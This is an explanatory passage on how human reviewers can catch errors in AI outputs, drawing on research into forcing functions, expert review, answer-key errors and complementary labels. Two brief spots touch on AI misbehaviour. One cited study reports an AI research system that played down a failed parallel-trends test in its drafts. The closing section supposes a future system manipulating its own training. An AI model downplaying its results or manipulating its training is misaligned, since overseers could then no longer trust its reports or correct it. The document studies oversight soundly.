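A second estimate is most useful when it errs in a different direction from the first, so Herzog and Hertwig tried to make people's second estimates draw on different knowledge. They had students guess the dates of 40 historical events. Then they asked 50 of them to consider the opposite, a technique that Lord, Lepper and Preston had described in 1984. These students assumed their first date was wrong, thought of reasons why, decided whether it was more likely too early or too late, and made a second estimate. Another 51 simply estimated again.

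Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the students who considered the opposite and by 0.3 points for those who just estimated again. About a quarter of the students who considered the opposite became less accurate. Averaging a student's first estimate with one from another student chosen at random improved accuracy by 7.1 points.

*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* (White and Antonakis, 2013) disputes the benefit of considering the opposite. Students who just estimated again repeated their first date in 20% of cases, compared with 1% for those who considered the opposite. Averaging two identical numbers changes nothing, and the difference between the groups disappeared when White and Antonakis used a measure of accuracy unrelated to how often people repeated themselves. *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (Herzog and Hertwig,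 2013) replies that people's reluctance to change their minds is a real part of the problem, so a measure need not exclude it, but accepts that the advantage depends on the measure. The small gain from averaging is therefore better established than any extra gain from considering the opposite.

These experiments used numerical guesses rather than verdicts on a long argument. The hospital could similarly average reviewers' confidence ratings, such as 70% and 50%. But averaging mostly removes random error. People who answer the same question twice draw on much the same knowledge, so an economist who overestimates savings because they trust the blood marker will probably overestimate them again in three weeks.

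### Committing before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person think. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases in advance.

They tested three forcing steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another one. Some participants had to choose before they saw the suggestion and could then change their choice. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion,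 and others had to click a button to see it. The table compares the combined results for these three designs with the results when participants saw the suggestion immediately and when they had no AI help.

| | No AI help | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
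| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On the questions that the AI got wrong, nearly half of the people without AI help found the right ingredient, but only 8% of those who immediately saw the AI's wrong suggestion did. The forcing steps recovered a little under half of that loss. They did not raise accuracy over all questions, because people also used the AI somewhat less when it was right. The published averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%.

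The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people stop and think, but does not show that committing to an answer first works better than the other two designs. Participants found the systems with forcing steps more complex.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent. All three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing steps can even worsen automation bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can overload people and lower their performance.

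Effort may explain part of this variation. *AI Watchdog* describes a similar problem with AI explanations, which reduced overreliance in five experiments with 731 people only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem from scratch. The hospital can make checking easier by attaching the relevant page of each cited paper to the claim it supports. It can also reserve the full five steps for the few claims the recommendation depends on, so that reviewers don't start filling in forms mechanically.

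Even if committing first improves accuracy only slightly, it records what each reviewer thought before the report could influence them. Suppose three of the four reviewers doubted the drug on the first day and all four approve it at the end. The hospital then knows that their agreement came partly from reading the same report, and it can ask whether the report gave them good reasons or merely sounded convincing.

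### Which errors more thought can reach

Reflection works best when a reviewer has the relevant knowledge but has not used it. Many of the people in the meal experiment could have found the right ingredient on their own, but stopped looking once they saw a suggestion. The pharmacologist could miss the wrong dose in the hospital's report in the same way. If the pharmacologist has already written down 5 mg from the trial papers, the 50 mg on page 12 will stand out.

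Reviewers can also catch persuasive errors if they search for evidence against the answer. A pharmacologist who doubted beforehand that the trial results apply to 79-year-olds has a reason to open every paper cited in the paragraph on age. Without that doubt, they may stop at the first paper that supports the answer. The combination error is harder to catch. A reviewer who asks "how could the total of 1,600 patients be wrong?" may compare the two overlapping papers, but only if they have both.

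The procedure can do harm when the reviewer and the AI share a bias. If the pharmacologist already believes that the blood marker predicts survival, they will write that down on the first day and then find the same claim in the report. Two independent judges will seem to agree, and the pharmacologist may become more confident for no good reason. Listing reasons against the claim could help, but only if one of those reasons leads them to a trial that counted deaths.

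Reflection helps least with knowledge gap errors. The lawyer can only guess at the adjustment for kidney function, however often they reconsider it, and averaging two guesses doesn't supply the knowledge they lack.

Research can teach reviewers things they could not work out by thinking. The ten people who used web search alone answered 73% of difficult questions correctly, although people like them did little better than chance before doing any research. But those questions named the two possible answers, so people knew what to look up. The lawyer would have to suspect the adjustment before investigating it. A search for "adjusting for kidney function" would turn up many sound studies that adjust for kidney function as it was before treatment began, and the lawyer could easily conclude that the report had followed normal practice.

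The lawyer can still help by saying early what they can't judge. If asked on the first day whether the estimate should adjust for kidney function at six months, they would probably write "50%, I can't judge this". After reading the report's confident explanation, they might write 80%. The first answer is more useful because the hospital can see from it that the statistician should check that page.

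## Choose experts and allow for what they miss

The statistician will quickly spot the faulty adjustment for kidney function, which the lawyer could miss even after a week of study. Experts also know what a sound answer should contain, so they can notice when something is missing.

Suppose the report summarises five trials of the drug but omits a sixth, which the sponsor stopped early because patients kept fainting. A lay reviewer could check every sentence in the report and find them all true without learning that the sixth trial took place. A pharmacologist who follows the field remembers that trial and asks why the report leaves it out.

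Experts also struggle to spot omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Before the experts open the report, the hospital can ask each of them to list what a good answer must cover, which makes gaps easier to see.

### Match the expert to the error

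The hospital chose its four reviewers because the report covers four subjects. It might choose differently if it started from the errors it fears.

| What could be wrong | Who might notice |
|---|---|
| The drug may work less well at 79 than at 62 | A geriatrician who treats heart failure |
| The estimate may adjust for something the drug changed | A statistician who specialises in treatment effects |
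| The blood marker may not predict survival | A researcher from a trial that counted deaths, or a critic of the marker |
| The report may count the same patients twice | Someone who compiles systematic reviews of trials |

The recommendation depends heavily on how the drug works in old age, but none of the four reviewers is a geriatrician. The kidney adjustment needs a statistician familiar with that kind of problem, since one who designs surveys may rarely meet it. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* likewise argues that medical journals should use reviewers who specialise in a type of study, such as randomised trials.

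Reputation is a less certain guide. Alam and Patel (2015) explain in *Peer review* that the journal *BMC Medicine* selects reviewers by their reputation and expertise in the subject and methods, but they admit that nobody has tested whether this produces good reviewers. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* cites a 2007 study by Callaham and Tercier in which no type of formal training or experience predicted how well people reviewed. The hospital should therefore prefer experts who have found errors in similar work, and it could plant a few errors of its own to see who finds them.

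Experts also need to be able to decline a claim. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, four PhD students each received about 1,000 problems and chose those they felt familiar enough to review. For each problem they chose, they had to write down a concern or state that they had found none, because a blank space could have meant either that they found nothing or that they never looked. But problems that nobody chooses go unchecked, so the hospital would need to look for another expert whenever all of its reviewers decline a claim.

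### How many planted errors do journal referees find?

Medical journals have measured what experts miss by planting errors in papers and sending them out for review. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports noted an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no difference to how many they found.

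Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They sent the reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%. The number found varied greatly between reviewers, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on the first paper according to *Keep calm and carry on*, so it matters which reviewer the hospital gets.

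Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will find most major errors, particularly errors to do with a study's context.

These counts may understate what the reviewers saw. One reviewer from a *BMJ* experiment of this kind wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. Someone who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. The hospital should ask its experts to finish the list anyway, because it may want to correct the report rather than throw it away.

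Stopping early is a less convincing explanation for some of the other misses. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment with a made-up paper in which 68% of reviewers missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. A reviewer who noticed this would presumably have mentioned it first.

A preliminary study of the *BMJ*'s reviewing, presented at the Peer Review Congress, found that the process was effective at detecting errors in how researchers had carried out their work, but much less effective at detecting errors in the underlying model that the work took for granted. The belief about the blood marker in the hospital's report is an error of the second kind.

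### Experts who checked an AI's ratings

Those experiments used papers written by people. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how well people with relevant experience catch errors in an AI system's judgements. The system, also called EduPanel, rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on features such as factual accuracy, pacing and the use of examples. They recruited 12 people from universities in Taiwan, all with at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. Each person rated 12 videos on 10 features. The videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science.

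The experts first rated every video without seeing the AI's ratings. They then saw the AI's rating and reasons for each feature, marked how much they agreed on a scale from 1 to 5, and could change their own rating. An agreement score of 1 or 2 counted as a flag. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had replaced some of its ratings with ones at least two points higher or lower. The analysis covered 26 of these planted errors, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh.

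| Rating shown to the expert | Share of experts' verdicts that flagged it |
|---|---|
| Planted error, 2 points from the AI's own rating | 29% |
| Planted error, 3 points away | 41% |
| Planted error, 4 points away | 55% |
| All planted errors | 44% |
| Correct AI rating | 10% |

Experts missed 45% of four-point errors, the largest the scale allows (a 1 in place of a 5, or the reverse). Across all planted errors, they caught 51% of the ratings that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. From their 312 verdicts on planted errors and 960 on correct ratings, we can calculate that about 137 of their roughly 233 flags were correct. A flag from one of these experts was a good reason to look again, but a pass was only weak evidence that the rating was right.

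The 44% comes from fairly favourable conditions. Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that could only be recognised with knowledge from outside the video, and cases where the experts didn't clearly agree. A similar group might do worse on the hospital's report, which contains knowledge gap errors. The reference ratings are also questionable, because a single researcher set them after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. But the experts could tell planted errors from correct ratings about equally well when Dong and colleagues used averages of the experts' first ratings as the reference instead.

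Experts seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of them where the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. About one in six of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the wrong rating. An expert who has already rated a video well should ignore a bad suggestion, so the low revision rate is only a limited concern. But an expert can also spot a problem without changing the score they hand in. If the hospital collected only final verdicts, it could lose the pharmacologist's objection to a paragraph in a report they otherwise approve. It should record objections separately. Dong and colleagues likewise suggest using disagreement with the AI as a signal for further review.

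### Experts who can stop the work

A checkpoint works differently when the work can't go ahead without the expert's approval. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares two versions of an AI system that carries out a whole social science project, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In one version, the AI worked unsupervised and wrote its own code to prepare the data and calculate the results. In the other, fixed programs did the calculations, and a human researcher had to approve the choice of question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish.

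Three economists or quantitative social scientists graded all 280 runs without being told which version had produced them. They judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the method could support a claim about causes, and whether the text matched the results. The majority decided each point. In the main experiment of 200 runs, 72% of the unsupervised runs contained a critical failure, compared with 16% of the supervised ones.

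The human gates caused only part of this difference, because the supervised version also used fixed programs. Zhu and colleagues separated the two in the other 80 runs.

| Share of runs with a critical failure | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so there were three fewer failures with the gates in one comparison and five fewer in the other. Either difference could be due to chance, although both are in the same direction.

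Runs that the researcher refused to publish also did not count as failures. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad studies from readers, but it means that 16% is not the share of studies with serious flaws. Among the 100 supervised runs in the main experiment, 35 still lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, compared with 69 of the unsupervised ones. Since only 16 supervised runs counted as failures, the researcher must have stopped at least 19 of those 35. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many sound studies the gates stopped, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Graders who saw a refusal at the end of a record would also have known that the run was supervised.

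In one of the stopped studies, the expert decided that a problem the AI had already reported was fatal. The AI compared rural and urban people before and after a health insurance scheme began in rural China, to measure whether the scheme had reduced inflammation. The comparison works only if the two groups were changing in parallel beforehand, and a standard test showed clearly that they were not. The AI reported the test in its early drafts but played it down. Later rounds of AI review took it more seriously, and the expert then refused to approve the paper.

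The gap between the two versions was largest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues found only two results for this dataset in PubMed, a database of medical literature, compared with more than 18,000 for the best-known of the four datasets. They suggest that supervision helps most where an AI system has seen little similar material in training. The evidence is thin, with 25 runs of each version per dataset, but it gives the hospital a reason to assign its experts first to the subjects with the least published research.

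### When the experts' own answers are wrong

All of these measurements assume that somebody knows the right answer, but that assumption can fail even in mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI tests AI systems on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. When other reviewers checked a random sample, they found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI later reported, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, that 2% of problems had known uncorrected errors, and assumed 10% to be cautious.

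In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and had people check them. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the resulting update in June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, addressing errors in 42% of them.

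The 5% and the 42% may not count the same kinds of error, and Epoch AI added problems between the two reviews. But a second review can also produce a low figure just because its reviewer misses errors too. If 42 of 100 problems are faulty and a reviewer notices one in eight of the faulty ones, they will report about 5.

The problems are also hard to check. A typical one takes a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Even a famous mathematician may be the wrong specialist. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, said the problems he looked at were "all not really in my area".

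FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can compare with a model's. After the answer key was corrected, AI models' scores rose, according to the news aggregator Backlist, as one would expect if the old key had marked some correct answers as wrong. Experts' answers to fuzzy questions could be wrong just as often, and the errors would be harder to find. So when an AI system and an expert disagree, the hospital should not assume the expert is right. Experts should write down their reasons as well as their verdicts, so that a colleague can check them later.

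### When experts disagree or leave their field

Experts often disagree with one another. Researchers measure this with statistics on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Before seeing the AI's ratings, the teachers in Dong and colleagues' experiment scored 0.38 on one of these, Krippendorff's alpha. The three graders in Zhu and colleagues' experiment scored 0.67 on another, Cohen's kappa, which is calculated as

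kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each passed half the studies, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.67 would mean they agreed on about 84%. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the graders had an easier job in one respect. They answered pass or fail against written criteria, while the teachers had to rate qualities such as visual design on a five-point scale.

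The teachers' agreement rose to 0.50 after they saw the AI's ratings. Seeing the same ratings would have drawn them closer together whether the ratings were right or wrong, though Dong and colleagues count the rise in the system's favour.

The hospital should find out why its experts disagree before it decides whom to believe. Suppose the pharmacologist thinks the drug will work in 79-year-olds and a geriatrician thinks it won't. One may have read a trial that the other hasn't, and can share it. Or "work" may mean fewer deaths to one and fewer hospital admissions to the other, in which case the hospital needs to ask a clearer question. They may also agree on the facts but disagree about values, such as how many falls are acceptable in return for a longer life.

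If the experts still disagree about the facts after all this, the evidence probably does not settle the matter. The hospital has found an error in any report that treats the matter as settled, even without knowing which expert is right.

Unanimous experts can be wrong too, especially outside their own field. One of the biology videos said that cells copy their DNA in prophase I, an early stage of meiosis (the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm), but they copy it before division begins. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so pooling their ratings would not have revealed the error. The experts had experience of teaching, but this question was about biology, and one of them commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

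### Would lay reviewers with good instructions do as well?

Experts are expensive, and in these experiments they missed more than half of the planted errors, so the hospital might reasonably ask whether it could use careful lay reviewers with good instructions instead.

Experts can pass on some of what they know through instructions. If the statistician writes "Check whether the analysis adjusts for anything measured after treatment began", the lawyer can look through the methods and find the adjustment for kidney function. The lawyer could also search a trial register for studies the report left out.

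The evidence on instructions is discouraging, though it doesn't test this kind of checklist. The research guidance in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did not help lay reviewers, but the guidance was poor. Training had only small effects on the *BMJ*'s reviewers, who were not laypeople. According to a summary on the website of ASAPbio, a non-profit concerned with scientific publishing, trained reviewers at first found more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. The benefit of a checklist might last longer, because reviewers would have it in front of them as they work.

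General instructions are probably not enough. The teachers who missed the mistake about DNA had a form that asked them to rate factual accuracy, but they didn't know the relevant facts.

None of these experiments gave the same errors to experts and to well-instructed lay reviewers, so they cannot show how much accuracy the hospital would lose by using laypeople. The hospital could run a small comparison by giving the lawyer the statistician's checklist and counting how many of the statistician's objections the lawyer also finds.

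Even a good checklist covers only the errors its author foresaw. Lay reviewers could use one to check the whole report, which would leave experts more time for claims where nobody can write down in advance what to look for.

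## Divide the answer among specialists

Experts check best within their own fields, so the hospital needs to ask each reviewer a question that falls inside theirs. It can divide the answer into parts and have a specialist check each one. Or, if the AI system has picked one of several possible answers, the hospital can ask specialists which options their knowledge rules out. Either way, somebody has to combine the verdicts, and that step can go wrong even if every specialist is right.

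### Divide by part

The hospital could give each reviewer a chapter of the report on the heart failure drug, but a single claim may run through several chapters. It is safer to start from the recommendation and list what must be true for it to be right:

- The drug reduced hospital admissions in the trials (statistician).
- It would do the same for patients aged 79 (pharmacologist, with help from a geriatrician).
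- The savings would be greater than the extra cost (health economist).
- The hospital may buy the drug without inviting competing bids (procurement lawyer).

Each specialist can now look for knowledge gap errors in a claim they understand, but the claims depend on one another. Suppose that, according to the report, the drug prevents 10 admissions a year for every 1,000 patients, an admission costs £5,000, and the drug costs £40,000 a year more than the current treatment for the same 1,000 patients. The hospital would save £50,000 on admissions, or £10,000 after paying the extra for the drug. Then the statistician corrects the 10 to 6. The hospital would now save only £30,000 on admissions and lose £10,000 overall. If the economist has already approved the cost model with the old figure in it, perhaps nobody will notice the loss.

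Each specialist should therefore list the figures and assumptions they took from someone else's part, and one person should compare the lists. That person doesn't need to be an expert in any of the four fields, but they must see every list and be able to reopen a part that a specialist has approved. They are also the most likely to notice that two papers describe the same 800 patients.

A single specialist can sometimes rule out an answer but can't confirm all of it. If the lawyer finds that the hospital cannot lawfully buy the drug without competing bids, the recommendation can't be followed as written, even if the other specialists approve of it. But it may still be wrong for medical, statistical or financial reasons when the lawyer finds no problem.

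### Divide by option

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a method based on a similar asymmetry. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. A statement that one particular option is wrong is called a complementary label.

The method needs questions with a fixed list of options and one specialist for each option. For every question, the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that person's field. The organiser gets the right answer (a full label) if the specialist says yes, and otherwise learns only that one option is wrong (a complementary label).

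Suppose the hospital also uses an AI system to suggest whether a patient's shortness of breath comes from the heart, lungs, blood or kidneys. To find out how often the system is right, the hospital takes 400 past cases and sends each to a heart, lung, blood or kidney specialist at random. About 100 cases will reach the specialist for the right option, who will say yes. In the other 300 or so, the specialist will reject the option in their own specialty.

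Those 300 rejections are enough to estimate the system's accuracy, although they leave the right answers unknown. When the system is right, its answer can never be the option that the specialist rejected. When it is wrong, its answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options, where K is the number of options. Because the hospital chose the specialist at random, the rejected option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). If A is the system's accuracy and q is the share of its answers that avoid the rejected option, then on average

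q = A + (1 − A) × (1 − 1/(K − 1)) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose the system's answer avoids the rejected option in 270 of the 300 cases. Then q is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.70. In the other 30 cases, the specialists rejected the system's answer. Each question has three wrong options, so a specialist would reject any given wrong answer only one time in three. The 30 rejections therefore suggest about 90 wrong answers, or 30% of the 300.

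The estimate is right on average but less precise than one from full labels. Yin and colleagues show that its variance with n complementary labels is

(A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n

In the example, the variance is 2.7 × 0.3/300, or 0.0027, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.052. With 300 full labels, the variance would be A(1 − A)/n, giving a standard error of about 0.026. To match that precision, the hospital would need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels, which is about 3.9 times as many here, or nearly 1,160. This multiple rises with the number of options and falls with accuracy. For a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options, it takes 71 complementary labels to match one full label.

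The hospital would also use the 100 cases in which a specialist said yes. Suppose the system was right in 74 of them. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates by weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance, so that the more precise one counts for more. Here the full labels get a weight of 0.58 and the complementary labels 0.42. The combined estimate is 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.034, which is smaller than that of either estimate alone.

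All of this assumes that the specialists are reliable, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reject the right option in 10 of the 100 cases where they should have said yes, and the system had answered 7 of those 10 correctly. The hospital then has 310 rejections, 37 of which match the system's answer. The estimate from rejections falls from 0.70 to 0.64, although the system has not changed. The method also depends on choosing the specialist at random. If specialists could choose which option to reject and picked the most tempting wrong one, they would reject the system's wrong answers too often and make it look less accurate than it is. Yin and colleagues recommend extending the method with existing techniques for biased or uncertain labels and say that fields may also overlap.

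### Catch one wrong answer

A doctor cannot tell from an estimated 30% error rate whether today's answer is wrong. Suppose it is, and each specialist judges one of K options. A randomly chosen specialist exposes the error by rejecting the option the AI chose or by confirming the right one. Any other specialist correctly rejects a third option, which does not show whether the AI's answer is wrong. The chance of exposing the error is therefore 2/K, or one in two with four options and one in eight with 16.

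When the AI chooses the wrong option, a reliable specialist in that option will always expose the error. If the system attributes a patient's symptoms to the heart, the hospital should therefore ask a cardiologist rather than a specialist picked at random.

The same targeted question would also measure one system's accuracy more precisely, since the share of yes answers is the accuracy. Labels from random questions, however, don't depend on what any system answered, so the hospital can use them again to score next year's system. Random questions also conceal the AI's answer from the specialist. If a cardiologist knows that the hospital only calls when the system has diagnosed a heart problem, the call itself tells them the system's answer before they have formed their own. To make the call less revealing, the hospital could mix in some cases where the system chose something else.

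Another difficulty is that the method treats "yes" as proof of the right answer, even though it starts from the observation that specialists can often rule out an option they cannot confirm. A cardiologist who finds signs of heart disease may not know whether the lungs are the real cause of the breathlessness. The hospital should allow "I can't rule it out" as a separate reply and treat it as less than approval.

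### Results with generated labels

Yin and colleagues checked the estimates on multiple-choice tests with known answers. The table shows results for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on three tests: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; MedQA-USMLE, made from US medical licensing exam questions; and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. For the two middle columns, they drew 300 labels of each kind, or 120 on GPQA, which is a small test. The last column combines the full labels with a larger set of complementary ones, K − 1 for every full label. Each estimate is the average of three runs, and the figure after ± is the average standard deviation within a run, in percentage points.

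| Test | Accuracy on the whole test | Estimate from full labels | Estimate from complementary labels | Estimate from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA-USMLE | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |

The average estimates from complementary labels came within about a percentage point of the accuracy on the whole test, but estimates from single runs were much less precise. Somebody with only the complementary labels from one run on MMLU-Pro could not have ruled out an accuracy of 65% or 90%.

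No specialist took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues had a program generate every complementary label by using the answer key to pick a wrong option at random. They did the same in two tests meant to resemble practical use, because collecting labels for tasks beyond any one expert would have cost too much. In one test, a model sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease, and its estimated accuracy was 70.4% from full labels and 68.8% from complementary ones. In the other, a model used a Japanese company's financial report to choose its industry from 16 options. With the original 496 reports, complementary labels gave an almost useless estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. The standard deviation fell to 5.9 points with 3,269 reports.

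The results therefore confirm the algebra and show how many labels the method needs. They cannot show how often a real cardiologist wrongly rules out heart disease, and the estimate can be badly wrong if that happens often.

Yin and colleagues also used the labels to improve AI systems. Two existing programs automatically search for good ways to arrange calls to a language model, normally scoring each arrangement by its accuracy. When given scores from complementary labels instead, both programs found arrangements that beat several designed by hand on GPQA, the medical abstracts and a mathematics test. Yin and colleagues tried the scores with and without the correction in the formula and reported whichever did better, so the reported gains are probably inflated. These labels also came from answer keys.

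The larger obstacle for the hospital is that the drug report is not a multiple-choice question. Its statistics, pharmacology, cost and law are parts of one argument and all have to hold, whereas heart, lungs, blood and kidneys are rival explanations, of which one is right. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open questions into lists of options. For example, when an online service fails, the engineers for each component can say whether it caused the failure. The hospital could do this for a narrow question within the report, such as why patients in one trial kept fainting, but not for the recommendation as a whole.

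### When another reviewer adds something

Once it has divided the report, the hospital may be able to afford a fifth reviewer. Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) offers a theory of when an extra observer helps. It describes each observer by a partition, which sorts every case the observer might meet into groups of cases the observer cannot tell apart. The observer must give the same verdict on every case in a group.

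The hospital's report has four possible versions, because the dose and the statistical analysis may each be right or wrong. The pharmacologist can judge only the dose, so they sort the versions into two groups, those with the right dose and those with the wrong one. The statistician also sorts them into two groups, by whether the analysis is right. Together they can tell all four versions apart. Mahran calls this combined partition the join. Two cases fall into the same group of the join only if no observer can tell them apart.

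A new observer therefore adds something if, and only if, they can tell apart at least one pair of cases that everyone else confuses. A second pharmacologist who draws the same distinctions as the first adds nothing in this sense. A ward nurse who knows much less pharmacology might add a great deal if they know that patients in their late seventies often skip the evening dose, because they could then tell a realistic treatment plan from an unrealistic one when nobody else could.

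Mahran applies the theory to published findings about AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Asking the same judge again adds no new distinctions, and asking a similar judge adds few. The theory is consistent with a finding by Goel and colleagues that a judge gives higher marks to a model whose mistakes resemble its own. But the theory is a mathematical model in a preprint, and Mahran did not test experimentally whether teams chosen this way find more errors.

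The model also leaves out lapses of attention. In the model, an observer always responds the same way to the same case, but a tired pharmacologist may miss a wrong dose that they would have caught on another day. A second pharmacologist can help catch such slips. Reviewers also need to do more than tell two cases apart, because they may see that two analyses differ without knowing which is right.

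The way reviewers' reports are joined also helps explain why combination errors survive. If two reviewers each read one of the papers on the 800 patients, together they have seen enough to discover the overlap, but if each reports only "this summary is accurate", that information is lost. The hospital should collect the reviewers' findings, such as dates, sample sizes and definitions, as well as their verdicts.

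### Put the verdicts back together

Some of the narrower questions will still be hard. In an example from AI safety given by Bowkis and colleagues, researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they can study it. Someone must then judge how much an experiment on that model reveals about the next real system. If they misjudge its relevance, every safety assessment that cites the experiment may be wrong. The hospital faces the same kind of question when it asks how much a trial in 62-year-olds reveals about 79-year-olds. Splitting the report doesn't answer that question, but it isolates it so that the right people can argue about it.

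Combining the answers is a separate difficulty. Reviewers can check a deductive argument one step at a time, because its conclusion follows if every step is right. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most evidence about safety is different, because each study only makes a conclusion more or less probable. How strongly ten studies together support a conclusion depends on what they share, which nobody can learn by checking each study separately.

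For example, suppose ten studies have all found an AI system safe, and that before them it seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each study was certain to find the system safe if it is, and had a 50% chance of doing so even if it isn't. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the system is safe. Together, they raise the odds from even to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), a probability of 99.9%.

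Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how such systems work, and that there is a 20% chance that it is false. If it is false, the studies would all come out favourable whether or not the system is safe. The chance that an unsafe system gets ten favourable results is then

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.201

A safe system is certain to get ten favourable results, so the odds that this system is safe are 1 to 0.201, or about 5 to 1. That is a probability of about 83%, and the chance that the system is unsafe has risen from roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6. No one made a mistake in any of the ten studies, given the assumption they started from.

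| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Odds after 5 studies | Odds after 10 studies | Odds after 20 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | Over 1 million to 1 |
| 1% | 24 to 1 | 91 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 5% | 13 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

With a 20% chance that the assumption is false, even a thousand more studies of the same kind could not raise the odds above 5 to 1. But one good test showing that the assumption holds would return the odds from the original ten studies to 1,024 to 1. So if five trials in the hospital's report all measure the blood marker, the hospital would learn more from one trial that counted deaths than from a sixth trial of the marker.

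The 20% is itself a judgement, and reviewers have no figure to enter for an assumption that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues say that some connections are easy to identify, as when two papers use the same technique, but that others will stay unknown. Connections can also appear suddenly. Several safety studies might assume that a system cannot manipulate its own training, and all of them would fail at once if a later system learned to do so.

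Bowkis and colleagues mention two possible remedies. The first comes from engineering, where analysts draw a diagram of which claims depend on which and attach probabilities to the links. In the hospital example, the diagram would show that five trials all support the recommendation through the blood marker. The second is to have an AI system replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. Another AI system would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have less to read and fewer connections to track, but a good score would show only that the new studies agree with the old ones, and both may contain the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues propose this as future research and report no results.

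### What proof checking left to mathematicians

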